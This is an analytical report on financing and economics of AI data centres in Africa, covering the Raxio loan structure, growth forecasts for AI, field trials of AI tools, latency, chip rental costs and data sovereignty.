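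New announcements can also make the total out of date within weeks. In April 2026, the American operator Equinix committed about $438 million to South Africa, and Morocco secured a $1.2 billion AI data centre project, according to Financial Fortune Media. Together these equal at least 40 per cent of all the money the association had counted from technology investors. Equinix has bought land for another 160 MW, but building it would cost about $1.8 billion, so the $438 million can pay for only the first part.

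The estimate for development banks is harder to check, because lenders often combine data centres with other digital projects. BusinessDay counted at least $1.2 billion announced for African digital infrastructure in 2025, largely from development finance institutions, but that total includes fibre networks and public digital services. The association's figure works out at less than $200 million a year for data centres, so both could be correct.

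The money is also concentrated in a few countries. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the World Bank's International Finance Corporation (IFC), describes project development in sub-Saharan Africa as sporadic and names South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco as the African countries attracting more investment. Investors look for reliable power, good fibre connections and predictable rules, so the countries that most need outside money for a data centre are often the least likely to get it on commercial terms.

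### Who takes the first loss? The Raxio deal

Development banks use blended finance to reach some of those countries. IFC, for example, lent to Raxio, a company founded in 2018 that builds small data centres in countries such as Uganda, Ethiopia and Ivory Coast. IFC signed the deal in March 2025 and invested that May, according to IFC's *Raxio DC*. Zawya's *World Bank backs Africa digital data push with 100mln Raxio deal* describes Raxio sites from Ethiopia to Angola.

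The loan provides up to $100 million towards ten data centres with a combined capacity of 13.5 MW. Stears' *Technology Transaction Brief* describes a $60 million senior loan and a $40 million subordinated loan. If Raxio runs short of money, it must repay the senior loan in full before the subordinated one. Up to $30 million of the subordinated loan is concessional, and $23 million of that comes from a part of the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for poor countries. Some of the rest comes from the GROW Facility, a blended finance fund that promotes gender equity, according to Business Wire.

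The whole project costs $293 million. IFC is providing all the subordinated debt and 36 per cent of the senior debt, which implies about $167 million of senior debt in total. If shareholders supply the rest, they have about $86 million at risk. The table shows who would lose money if the data centres were worth less than they cost.

| Who put the money in | Amount | Loss if the sites are worth $180m | Loss if they are worth $150m |
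|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $86m | $86m | $86m |
| IFC's subordinated loan | $40m | $27m | $40m |
| Senior lenders, including IFC | $167m | none | $17m |

Losses fall first on the shareholders and then on the subordinated lenders. If the concessional part shares losses equally with the rest of the subordinated loan, public and donor funders would lose about $20 million in the milder case and all $30 million in the worse one. The senior lenders lose nothing until the sites have lost more than $126 million in value.

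IFC has not published the interest rates, but invented ones can show how the subsidy works. If a commercial lender would charge 14 per cent for a subordinated loan and the concessional lender charges 5 per cent, Raxio saves $2.7 million a year on $30 million. That is equivalent to cutting the rate on all its $207 million of debt by 1.3 percentage points. Senior lenders may also accept a lower rate, because subordinated lenders take losses before they do. Each percentage point off the senior debt would save about $1.7 million a year.

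IDA could have shared the risk differently by promising to repay a commercial lender's $30 million loan if Raxio failed to. Under this guarantee, IDA would have paid nothing at the start, but Raxio would have paid the lender's interest and probably a fee for the guarantee. IFC's *At the Frontiers of Finance* (2024) lists guarantees and subordinated loans among the tools that absorb enough risk to make a project acceptable to investors. It gives the example of a solar plant in Somalia, where IDA's support let the World Bank's own insurer and other investors go ahead and kept electricity affordable.

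For the countries where Raxio builds, the main advantage over a loan like Konza's is that their governments are not the borrowers. If Raxio attracts too few customers, its investors and lenders lose money, but those governments owe nothing unless they have made a separate promise. The public risk falls on IDA, whose money comes largely from richer governments. Poor countries still give something up, because IDA could have used the $23 million to help them in other ways.

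It is unclear whether Raxio needed the subsidy. According to Business Wire, it had already raised equity from the investors Roha and Meridiam, and debt from Proparco and the Emerging Africa and Asia Infrastructure Fund. But Proparco and the fund also exist to finance development, so much of the earlier money was not ordinary commercial lending either. A purely private investor might have built in Nairobi or Johannesburg rather than in Ethiopia.

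Small sites are also expensive. Raxio's ten sites will average only 1.35 MW each and cost almost $22 million per MW, nearly twice the association's worldwide figure for a standard data centre. At that size, Raxio cannot get the savings that Issur of Airtel Africa expects from a 40 MW site. If a country's market is too small for a larger site, a subsidy makes it possible to build a data centre, but construction is still expensive.

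### Jantio's reply to ECA

Konza is a good example of what Jantio warned against in his April 2026 reply to ECA. He thinks ECA explains where the funds might come from but says too little about how they would produce a return. He does not object to borrowing itself, but proposes a different order: "structure → monetize → scale → finance".

Before raising most of the money, a government would settle who owns the service, who carries which risk and who pays. Jantio wants public-private partnerships to share risk as well as supply money. He would favour projects that can return their capital for use elsewhere over those that stay local and need continual public support.

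Jantio also doubts that Africa should try to copy the computing infrastructure of the United States or China, which have more capital and better technology. He sees a better opportunity in using data centres to support applications and services that African firms could sell worldwide.

The record mostly supports his point about revenue. Kenya built Konza before it had a pricing strategy that covered costs, and Senegal opened a data centre before its public bodies were ready to use it. Raxio is closer to his model, since it operates in several countries and builds in phases, but its ten sites are too new to show whether the model is profitable.

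Jantio's order is harder to follow for a new service. A bank is unlikely to sign a long contract for AI computing that does not exist yet, and Cassava had to buy chips before it could show that customers would fill its Cape Town site. He gives no worked example or figures to show who should pay for that first step.

Financing a data centre without borrowing does not necessarily protect taxpayers either. A private operator at Konza could ask the government to guarantee yearly payments, as Microsoft and G42 did at Olkaria, and such a promise can cost the government as much as a loan.

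African lenders at Tangier partly agreed with Jantio's diagnosis. Haytham Elmaayergi of the African Export-Import Bank said the problem was "a shortage of bankable projects" and weak cooperation between institutions, according to the UN's *Africa Renewal*. Lenders have a reason to blame projects instead of their own interest rates. Other participants there did mention high borrowing costs and unstable currencies, but better loan terms would not have made Konza bankable.

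### The $60 billion fund and other plans

In April 2025, African governments adopted an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, which proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Aimuengheuwa reports that the declaration also led to an Africa AI Council of seven technology ministers and eight independent members. The $60 billion is at least ten times what technology investors and development banks together have committed to African data centres. If all of it were spent on AI data centres, it would pay for roughly 1,700 to 2,300 MW.

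The fund seems to be more a target than a pool of money. In November 2026, a year and a half after Kigali, former African Development Bank president Akinwumi Adesina proposed another fund, of $10 billion, for AI and frontier technology, to anchor a wider $50 billion, as Whitehead reported in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026). A new anchor fund would be less necessary if the first had already raised its money.

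The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a plan that is further along, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They launched it in Nairobi in February 2026, and officials met in Abidjan that October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). It will start in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The initiative is meant to widen the use of AI and may spend a good deal on skills and software, so data centres are likely to get only part of whatever it raises.

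### After Tangier

The next ministerial call came from African Union ministers for communications and technology, who met in Libreville, Gabon, on 29 and 30 October 2026. They urged governments to speed up the digital projects in the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa, the continent's shared list of cross-border projects. ECA published their call on 6 November. At the experts' meeting beforehand, Robert Lisinge, who directs ECA's work on technology and infrastructure, asked ECA and its partners to help countries build regional data centres, and to plan energy and digital policy together.

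This took up two ideas from Tangier, shared data centres and joint planning with power, but ECA's account of the meeting mentions no new money for either. The ministers who asked for faster delivery run technology ministries. Finance ministers would have to sign the loans or guarantees, and in April they had asked one another only to "explore and carry out" joint investment plans. Lisinge also mentioned a UN initiative, launched in September 2026, to help countries develop their electricity grids. If it leads to new power lines, it could help data centres more than another declaration would.

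In the same month, the African Development Bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide investment boom in AI and computing (Whitehead, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*, 2026). This fits the capacity figures, since even Morocco's $1.2 billion project is small by the standards of American AI companies. But a lack of investment is a weak reason to build quickly. The Bank's report on Diamniadio, also from November, describes a data centre project that ran out of time and money before it had any computers.

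The Bank's main response is to get African financial institutions to work together more closely. Its president, Sidi Ould Tah, presented a framework for this to a summit in Luanda on 3 November, according to allAfrica's *AFIS 2026* (2026). The Bank also wants Africa to rely more on its own savings, which the analyst Chris Humphrey calls "no easy fix" in allAfrica's *Africa's Funding Focus Needs to Change* (2026). Closer cooperation could help with a project like Raxio's, where several lenders each take a different share of the risk, but it would help Konza less, because Konza already has its loan and now needs paying customers.

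## Would more computing capacity raise African growth?

More data centres would probably add little to African growth by themselves. Most of the gain from AI goes to the people and firms that use it, and they can often do so through servers abroad. ECA's own research found that skills and industrial upgrading raise productivity consistently, while digital technology gives short-term boosts. The IMF expects AI to add 0.2 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over the next decade if countries remain as unprepared as they are now, and about 4 per cent if electricity, internet access and skills improve.

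### Zero, negative or slightly positive?

ECA bases its case for technology on its finding that total factor productivity, the growth left over after counting extra capital and labour, added nothing significant to Africa's annual growth of 3.5 per cent. ECA calls the contribution negative in its executive summary, but gives no figure there or in its issues paper.

Both descriptions could come from nearly the same data. The remainder depends on how much of national income economists attribute to capital, which is hard to measure where most people work for themselves. A market trader's earnings, for example, are partly a wage and partly a return on the stall and the stock. The table uses the same invented economy as before, in which capital grows by 5 per cent a year, the workforce by 2.5 per cent and output by 3.5 per cent.

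| Capital's share of income | Growth from capital | Growth from labour | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.5 points | 1.75 points | +0.25 points |
| 40 per cent | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 points | 1.25 points | −0.25 points |

Raising the assumed share from 40 to 50 per cent changes the result from zero to a negative number, without any change in the economy. The remainder also combines the effects of technology, the quality of institutions and unmeasured inputs, among other things. Mobile money could have made African firms more efficient, but the accounts would show zero if wars and power cuts had reduced efficiency by the same amount.

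The productivity chapter of the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* (April 2026) estimates that total factor productivity added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth in sub-Saharan Africa over the past 25 years, according to Finance in Africa's *New report exposes sub-Saharan Africa’s three decade productivity stagnation*. Over 25 years, that makes output about 6 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The estimate is slightly higher than ECA's, but the two do not conflict because ECA's also covers North Africa. In economies that depend on natural resources, productivity's contribution has been negative since the commodity boom ended.

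Output per worker in the invented economy rises by 1 per cent a year because firms keep adding machines, but IMF figures show that it has hardly changed in sub-Saharan Africa since 1991. ECA's *Issues and challenges regarding sustainable economic transformation in Africa* (2026) attributes this to the many people who left farming for informal work in towns, such as street trading, that produces little more per hour.

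### How a data centre enters the accounts

A data centre can raise measured growth while it is being built, even if nobody uses it later, because construction counts as output. Imported chips add nothing to it at this stage, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. In its December overview, ECA credited a significant part of Africa's recent growth to infrastructure investment and named Konza, home of Kenya's loss-making data centre, as an example.

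Once the site opens, it has to produce enough to justify the capital invested in it. If a country produces $100 billion a year with $250 billion of capital, and capital earns 40 per cent of income, each dollar of capital yields an average of 16 cents a year. A $400 million data centre would then have to add $64 million a year to output to match the rest of the economy. If it adds less, total factor productivity falls, because output has risen by less than that much capital would normally add.

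A 20 MW site that earns $106 million a year after running costs when it is 85 per cent full would pass this test, but it would fail if it were less than about half full. The actual threshold is higher because chips lose value so quickly.

Even the full site would give this economy a one-time increase in output of only about 0.1 per cent. For growth to stay higher, the country would have to keep opening successful sites, or firms would have to keep finding better uses for the computing.

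### What ECA's statistics can show

ECA says it combined statistical analysis with case studies, and its issues paper reports that "measurable productivity and growth dividends are associated with technology adoption". Neither the paper nor the executive summary gives the countries or years the result covers, the statistical method, or the size of the effect, so a finance minister cannot use it to calculate a return on investment.

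ECA gives results by sector. The table adds each sector's share of African output in 2024 and what a 10 per cent rise in its productivity would be worth.

| Sector | ECA's finding | Share of output | Value of a 10 per cent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Most consistent gains | 11.3 per cent | 1.1 per cent of output |
| Services | Rapid, significant gains | 49.0 per cent | 4.9 per cent of output |
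| Agriculture | Limited gains | 17.9 per cent | 1.8 per cent of output |

Manufacturing gains most reliably, but services are more than four times as large, so a modest improvement in services would do more for the economy. But ECA warns that Africa has too few skilled people to sustain growth in services. It also found that service firms innovate mainly by adapting existing technology and business models, with little formal research. A firm that takes payments by phone or plans deliveries with an app needs a reliable connection more than a local supply of AI chips.

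The association ECA describes could have several explanations. Technology may make countries grow, but growing countries can also afford more technology, and a competent government may bring both. ECA writes elsewhere that the benefits of readiness for new technology come after a delay. Comparing each country's readiness with its growth some years later would help show which came first, but good government could still explain both.

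Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen used a better test for cause in their 2019 study of fast internet in Africa. Undersea cables reached different coasts at different times, and inland they helped mainly places already linked to the land network. Using data from 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen compared employment in connected and unconnected places before and after the cables arrived. Employment rose in the connected places, with little sign that jobs had moved there from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that fast internet raises employment, but the study did not measure the effect of AI data centres, and a country can have fast internet without one.

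### Skills or data centres first?

The finding in the executive summary most relevant to ECA's advice is that skills and industrial upgrading are "consistent drivers of productivity and output", while information and communications technologies "provide short-term boosts". ECA's *Forthcoming economic report calls for innovation-driven growth to accelerate structural transformation* (2026) calls skills a "decisive lever".

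A short-term boost may still be worth having. If a technology raises growth from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent for two years and growth then returns to normal, output stays about 2 per cent higher than it would have been. If growth later drops below normal until the gain has gone, output ends up where it would have been anyway. ECA does not specify which it found. Studies of this kind usually measure digital technology by phone and internet use, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of data centres.

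Still, it is weak support for building data centres first. Karingi nevertheless argued at the launch that countries should build shared infrastructure, "beginning with data centres", in the words of African Business' *Frontier technologies offer Africa a way out of low productivity*. Sharing would cut the cost for each country, but it would not create the engineers, managers and trained workers who, according to ECA's own evidence, turn technology into output.

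Those people are scarce. According to a 2019 source that ECA cites, only half of African countries had computer education in their school programmes, compared with 85 per cent of countries elsewhere. Farming employs more Africans than any other sector, but it had only 2.5 per cent of the jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 16 African countries with data for 2022.

The slow pace of education is a better reason to train adults than to buy chips early. A child who starts school in 2026 will not reach the labour market until the late 2030s, and supporters of building now can argue that firms need computing before then. But chips bought in 2026 will probably be out of date by 2031, while a worker who learns to use AI well can apply the skill to later chips and models.

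### Forecasts from 0.2 per cent to almost a third

ECA's issues paper includes one forecast of AI's effect on output, a gain of 5.6 per cent by 2030. It comes from a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, published five years before ChatGPT was released. The figure is an average for Africa, Oceania and the developing countries of Asia, a group that includes Nigeria, Australia and India. If Africa produced a quarter of the group's output, a gain of 2 per cent in Africa and 6.8 per cent in the other countries would produce the same average.

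Over half of the worldwide gain PwC forecast came from people buying more, rather than from higher productivity, because PwC expected AI to make products better or more personal. That part of the forecast does not address ECA's problem, which is how little Africa produces with the labour and capital it has. PwC also sells advice on AI, so it had reason to expect large gains.

A newer IMF study, *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), estimates AI's effect on output in sub-Saharan Africa alone. If countries stay at their current level of preparedness, AI adds 0.2 per cent to output over the next decade, which three of the team call "little more than a rounding error" in *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (allAfrica, 2026). If countries put the foundations in place and AI spreads beyond the firms that are already online, the gain is about 4 per cent, or 0.4 percentage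 points of extra growth a year.

So 95 per cent of the larger gain depends on things that most African countries do not yet have. In a $100 billion economy, the gain in the unprepared case is $200 million a year by the end of the decade. A government that needs $70 million of extra output a year to cover the interest on a $100 million loan would need its data centre to account for more than a third of that gain.

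McKinsey estimated in 2025 that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) could be worth $61 billion to $103 billion a year to Africa if firms used it at scale. That December, the African Development Bank published a much higher forecast for the continent of up to $1 trillion in extra output by 2035.

| Forecast | Region | When | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Africa, Oceania and developing Asia | 2030 | 5.6 per cent |
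| McKinsey, 2025 | Africa | Once firms use AI at scale | 1.8 to 3.0 per cent |
| African Development Bank, 2025 | Africa | 2035 | Up to 29 per cent |
| IMF, current preparedness | Sub-Saharan Africa | Next decade | 0.2 per cent |
| IMF, better foundations | Sub-Saharan Africa | Next decade | About 4 per cent |

The percentages for McKinsey and the Development Bank are their dollar figures as shares of Africa's current output of $3.4 trillion. The Bank's $1 trillion estimate is the hardest to believe, because it would require AI alone to add more than 2 percentage points to annual growth, several times what the IMF expects even with better foundations.

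In June, the World Bank (2026) looked at how electricity and information technology had affected productivity, to judge what AI might do. Electricity is a discouraging precedent for Africa, because it transformed American factories a century ago, yet hundreds of millions of Africans still live without it. The title of the Bank's October report on the region, *Building AI-Readiness*, suggests that the Bank shares the IMF's view of what has to come first.

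The IMF also expects more from ordinary reforms than from AI. A commentary for the IMF (2026) estimates that output could rise by about 20 per cent within five to ten years if governments closed half the gap with leading emerging markets in areas such as governance, business regulation and openness to trade, and kept the economy stable. That is five times the larger AI estimate. The economist Nikola Spatafora worked on both. The two gains probably overlap, since a country with better-run power companies would also be readier for AI. Reforms can be harder to deliver than a building, but many cost a finance ministry little and none will be out of date in five years.

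### What trials of AI have found

All these forecasts depend on assumptions about how much AI helps people at work. Trials measure this directly, and researchers have run a few in Africa.

The best evidence from schools comes from a trial in Benin City, Nigeria, published in 2025 by a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone. The team used a lottery to decide which secondary school students could join a six-week after-school programme, where they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Students in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the others, a large gain for six weeks and enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. However, the other students got no extra lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from more time with a teacher.

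In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. A study of the tool, also from 2025, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better afterwards. OpenAI sells the model behind the tool, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

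The evidence from firms is less encouraging. In an earlier trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the AI had made no difference on average to sales and profits. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15 per cent, while struggling ones did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. The result fits ECA's finding on skills, because the AI helped owners who could judge its advice and hurt some who could not.

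ECA's best numbers on farming come from technologies other than AI. It cites a genetically modified maize that yields 35 to 50 per cent more than ordinary varieties in a drought, and solar-powered irrigation kits that halved water and energy costs for small farmers in Kenya. The IMF team mentions a Kenyan farmer who gets planting advice on a basic phone, but gives no figure for the harvest.

These trials were short and measured test scores, errors or profits, which are hard to translate into national output. They used GPT-4 or closely related models. Today's models are much better, so a new trial might show larger gains. It might also show the same split between strong and weak businesses, since better advice does not give a struggling shop more customers or cheaper credit.

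### Using AI and hosting it

The students, clinicians and shopkeepers in the three trials used OpenAI's models over the internet, so none of the trials needed an AI data centre in Nigeria or Kenya. They needed devices, a connection and, in the school and the clinics, trained people to work alongside the AI. A country can get most of these gains even if the computing happens abroad.

Hosting data centres brings a much smaller gain, from selling computing. In the $100 billion economy, widespread use of AI is worth about $4 billion a year on the IMF's better estimate. To earn as much from hosting, the country would need almost 40 data centres that each cleared $106 million a year. At 20 MW each, they would together have more than twice the active capacity of all Africa's data centres today.

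Some of the income from hosting would also leave the country. A foreign owner's profits would go abroad, and so would the interest on a foreign loan. Replacing $250 million of chips every five years would cost $50 million a year, nearly half of the $106 million, and almost all of that $50 million would pay for imports.

Data centres also employ few people. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that favours data centres, estimated in 2017 that a typical American data centre employs 1,688 local workers during construction but supports only 157 local jobs a year after that. If a $400 million African site also supported 157 lasting jobs, each would cost about $2.5 million. Sub-Saharan Africa needs more than 20 million good jobs a year, according to Finance in Africa.

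Gatete has a better argument about jobs. He writes that a data economy would employ people to collect, label and analyse data and to build AI services, as well as to run the computers. A data centre is comparable to a port, which employs few people itself but lets many other firms trade. Unlike a port, though, a data centre doesn't have to be in the country it serves, since an analyst in Accra can work on a server in Johannesburg or Dublin.

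ECA's issues paper gives a more optimistic figure of "230 million digital jobs" in Africa by 2030. That figure comes from an IFC estimate of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa that will require digital skills. Many of them will be existing jobs in shops, offices and workshops. The estimate is a good reason to spend on training, but it does not show how many jobs new technology will create.

Local computing can still increase the use of AI, for example where the law stops a hospital from sending records abroad. It could also help if it were cheaper than foreign computing, but AI chips seem to cost more to rent in Africa, and a bank or hospital that had to pay the difference would probably use AI less.

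The IMF team includes data infrastructure among the foundations for AI, alongside power, broadband and skills, but wants governments to support it regionally and only "where viable". In April the IMF advised governments to start with low-cost uses of AI in tax collection and financial inclusion, according to News Ghana's *IMF Tells Africa*. Tax collection is a sensible place to start for a government that may want to borrow later, because collecting more of what it is owed can make a data centre easier to afford or the loan unnecessary. South Africa's revenue authority already uses data analysis to choose which taxpayers to audit.

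## Does Africa need to own its data centres?

Most African countries can use AI without owning a data centre, because renting computing power abroad is usually cheaper and, for most purposes, fast enough. Local capacity makes more sense for sensitive records and for services that must keep running when an undersea cable breaks. But a local data centre does little to protect records if a foreign company runs it, and almost any data centre in Africa will depend on foreign chips and software.

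ECA argues for local capacity in its issues paper because, when a country depends on data centres outside Africa, costs "can be higher", delays "can be longer" and the risk of exposing medical, financial or security data "can be greater". In their statement, included in ECA's conference report, the ministers dropped the word "can" and said that Africa's small share of the world's data centres "increases costs, causes delays and generates risks". The issues paper's wording is more accurate, because all three effects depend on the country and on what it uses the computers for.

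### Does distance slow AI down?

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. It has to reach the server and come back, so:

shortest response time in milliseconds (ms) = distance in kilometres ÷ 100

Kampala is about 3,000 km from Johannesburg, so no cable could bring the response time below 30 ms. Real times are longer because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. In *African Last-Mile Latency*, Ajao, who writes for the hosting company Africloud, measured a best-case time of 62 ms from Johannesburg to Uganda. *Measuring Cloud Latency in Africa* gives more typical figures, from connections that Babasanmi and Chavula tested in September 2021 from 17 African countries to Amazon's and Microsoft's South African data centres.

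| User in | Server in | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Johannesburg | 4 ms | Ajao |
| Morocco | Lisbon | 11 ms | Ajao |
| Uganda | Johannesburg | 62 ms | Ajao |
| Nigeria | Lisbon | 70 ms | Ajao |
| 17 African countries (median) | South Africa (Microsoft) | 74 ms | Babasanmi and Chavula |
| 17 African countries (median) | South Africa (Amazon) | 84 ms | Babasanmi and Chavula |

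The nearest server to an African firm is sometimes outside Africa. A Moroccan firm gets a much faster response from Lisbon than a Ugandan firm gets from Johannesburg. Ajao reports in *Serve 42 African Markets From One Cloud Account* that, in the best case, 42 of 53 African countries are within 70 ms of Lisbon, Lagos or Johannesburg, though real times may be 10 to 30 per cent longer.

Most AI work, including chatbots and training, can tolerate such delays. A hospital can have a batch of X-rays read overnight, for example. Delays can add up when software sends a model many questions in turn. Twenty questions add 2 seconds of delay if the server is 100 ms away, and 0.8 seconds if it is 40 ms away. But if the model takes a second to answer each question, the whole job takes 22 seconds instead of 20.8.

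Live conversation benefits more, because people notice short pauses in speech. A robot arm or a driverless vehicle may need answers within a few milliseconds, so its computer has to be on board or nearby. Even a data centre in the capital might be too far away. TechAfrica News reports that AI's sensitivity to delay makes processing abroad "increasingly inefficient", but this applies to only some uses of AI.

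Better connections can also shorten delays. Babasanmi and Chavula found traffic from Botswana to Cape Town, in neighbouring South Africa, being routed through the United Kingdom. A direct link between the two networks would fix that without a new data centre. The satellite internet service Starlink opened gateways in Johannesburg and Nairobi, which cut delays by more than 80 per cent in the markets they serve, according to tech.africa's *Starlink now outpaces local ISPs across Africa, Ookla finds*.

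The risk of losing connection when undersea cables break is a stronger argument for local servers than delay is. *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025) notes that much of Africa relies on a few undersea routes to Europe, which makes its connections slow and fragile. In March 2024, damage to several cables off Ivory Coast disrupted the internet across West Africa. A hospital that stores its records in its own city can keep working through such a break, but one that relies on an AI model in Europe can't unless it has a backup.

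### Is it cheaper to rent nearby?

Renting AI chips seems to be more expensive in Africa. In May 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for $13.55 an hour there, compared with a benchmark of about $7.30. At those rates, a firm that needs eight chips for 100 hours would pay $10,840 in Africa and about $5,840 at the benchmark price.

Sending data abroad also costs money, which *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists among the problems of relying on foreign clouds. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, though, the firm would have to move 50,000 gigabytes to lose the $5,000 it had saved. Few AI jobs need that much, since text questions and answers are tiny. ECA's argument about cost works better for video. A broadcaster that sends viewers a million gigabytes a month from abroad would pay $100,000 a month at the same rate, but it needs ordinary servers near its viewers, not AI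 chips.

Whether to own chips or rent them is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the buyer will use them. At Cassava's planned cost of $60,000 per chip, a five-year loan at 10 per cent costs $15,800 a year. Electricity adds about $3,300 if the chip runs all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $19,100. The break-even point is:

hours of use a year = yearly cost of owning ÷ rent per hour

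| Rent per chip-hour | Use at which owning costs the same | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| $13.55 (African price) | 1,410 hours | 16 per cent |
| $7.30 (benchmark) | 2,620 hours | 30 per cent |
| $3.00 (invented price for a long contract) | 6,370 hours | 73 per cent |

A ministry that uses a chip six hours a day on 250 working days needs 1,500 hours a year. Renting at the benchmark price would cost it $10,950, a little over half the cost of owning. A phone company that uses its chips day and night would do better to buy them. The calculation somewhat understates the case for renting, because it leaves out staff and repairs, and because renters can switch when better chips arrive. Renting abroad means paying in dollars, but owners also need dollars to replace imported chips.

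### Whose law reaches the data?

ECA's third reason, the exposure of sensitive data, concerns data sovereignty. ECA's background note for the Tangier round table says that national control of data centres keeps citizens' records "protected from foreign legal claims". That may be true if a local company runs the data centre, but often isn't if a foreign company does.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Under the American law, the CLOUD Act, officials still need a warrant or another legal order, but an African government may have no say in whether they get one.

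Suppose a Kenyan hospital keeps its records with an American cloud company in Ireland. If the hospital moves them to the same company's data centre in Johannesburg, South African law replaces Irish law, but American law still applies. If it moves them to a Kenyan company in Nairobi, Kenyan law applies, and an American court would usually have no claim to them unless the company also did business in the United States. Moving the records to Johannesburg would put them in Africa, as ECA wants, but they would still be in a foreign country.

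Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which made up 48 per cent of the total value. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 per cent of the total and were concentrated in fewer countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Kenya and Namibia had both American and Chinese operators. These estimates are rough because the team could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects.

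The kind of service matters as well as the operator's nationality. Richardson and colleagues count Raxio, the company that IFC supported, as American. But a company that only rents out space usually can't read what is on its tenants' servers, so a court order against it may produce little data. A cloud company that manages the servers often can. Customers can prevent this by encrypting stored records and keeping the key, but records normally have to be decrypted before an AI model can work on them. Encryption therefore protects an archive well, but is less effective for a diagnosis tool.

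Storing data locally also has risks. ECA's issues paper says that many African countries lack a cybersecurity strategy and a team to respond to attacks. More than 40 have data protection laws, but enforcement often lags, according to Aimuengheuwa. Medical records could be less safe in a poorly defended ministry building than with a large company in Dublin. A local data centre also makes it easier for a government to spy on its own citizens, a risk that ECA does not address in its three reasons.

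### A local building with foreign parts

A data centre can be in one country while its owner, its operator and the makers of its chips and software are in others. Kenya owns the data centre at Konza and Senegal owns the one at Diamniadio, but Huawei built both. Cassava's site in Cape Town uses Nvidia chips.

A foreign supplier or its government can exert control through any of these. If Washington stopped selling AI chips to an African country, a data centre there would keep its existing chips, but they might be out of date within five years. If a software company stopped sending updates, the site would become less secure within months. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the United States could also use American operators to regulate computers already installed abroad.

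In its issues paper, ECA acknowledges that imported hardware, software and cloud services expose African economies to shortages, price swings and "technology lock-in", which makes it expensive to change supplier. It adds that foreigners pay for much of the construction, which raises worries about surveillance and control. ECA's background note recommends keeping physical control of hardware and using open-source technology, which any company can maintain. Open-source software is a practical remedy, but no African country can make its own advanced AI chips.

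Américo Muchanga, Mozambique's communications minister, had a more realistic aim. According to ECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (2026), he told the round table that sovereignty does not mean isolation. He said countries should classify their data and decide which must stay on their own premises or in a national cloud. Tax, health and police records might need that protection, but rainfall data and school textbooks probably don't. The more data a government can leave out, the smaller the data centre it needs.

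### Five ways to get computing power

A government has more choices than building its own data centre or sending everything to Europe.

| Option | Cost to the government | Control | Response time | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre | High, especially per user in a small country | Strongest, if a local body runs it | Shortest for most users | Years (eight at Konza) |
| Shared regional data centre | Lower, because members divide it | Depends on the host and a treaty | Short if the region's networks connect directly | Years, after a treaty |
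| Data embassy | Rent and a few servers | Own law by treaty, but an operator's home state may have a claim | Depends on the host | Months or more, after a treaty |
| Foreign company's cloud in Africa | Fees for use | Host's law and the company's home law | 4 ms to over 80 ms from South Africa | Minutes to weeks |
| Renting abroad | Lowest for occasional use of AI chips | Foreign law only, except by contract | 11 ms for Morocco, often 70 to 100 ms or more elsewhere | Minutes to weeks |

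A data embassy is a set of servers that a state keeps in another country but governs under its own law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it stores copies of important government records. Participants in Tangier recommended data embassies, and Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) says they could spare smaller economies the cost of building data centres alone.

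A data embassy works best as a backup. If war or a flood destroyed the servers at home, the state would still have its land register. The treaty restrains the host government, but the servers might still be subject to American law if an American company ran them. A data embassy would also be an expensive way to run AI for the public, since millions of users would need far more than a few servers.

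A government could also combine these options. It could keep health records on its own servers in rented space at home, store a backup in a data embassy, and rent chips abroad to train a model on rainfall data. This would cost much less upfront than building an AI data centre, and the government could drop the parts that didn't work.

### Could countries share one?

Karingi suggested shared data centres when he presented the 2026 report, and the ministers invited one another to plan them. In their draft statement, the ministers also ask Africa's regional economic communities, such as those of West and East Africa, to help countries pool resources for data infrastructure. The African Union's AI strategy favours shared regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

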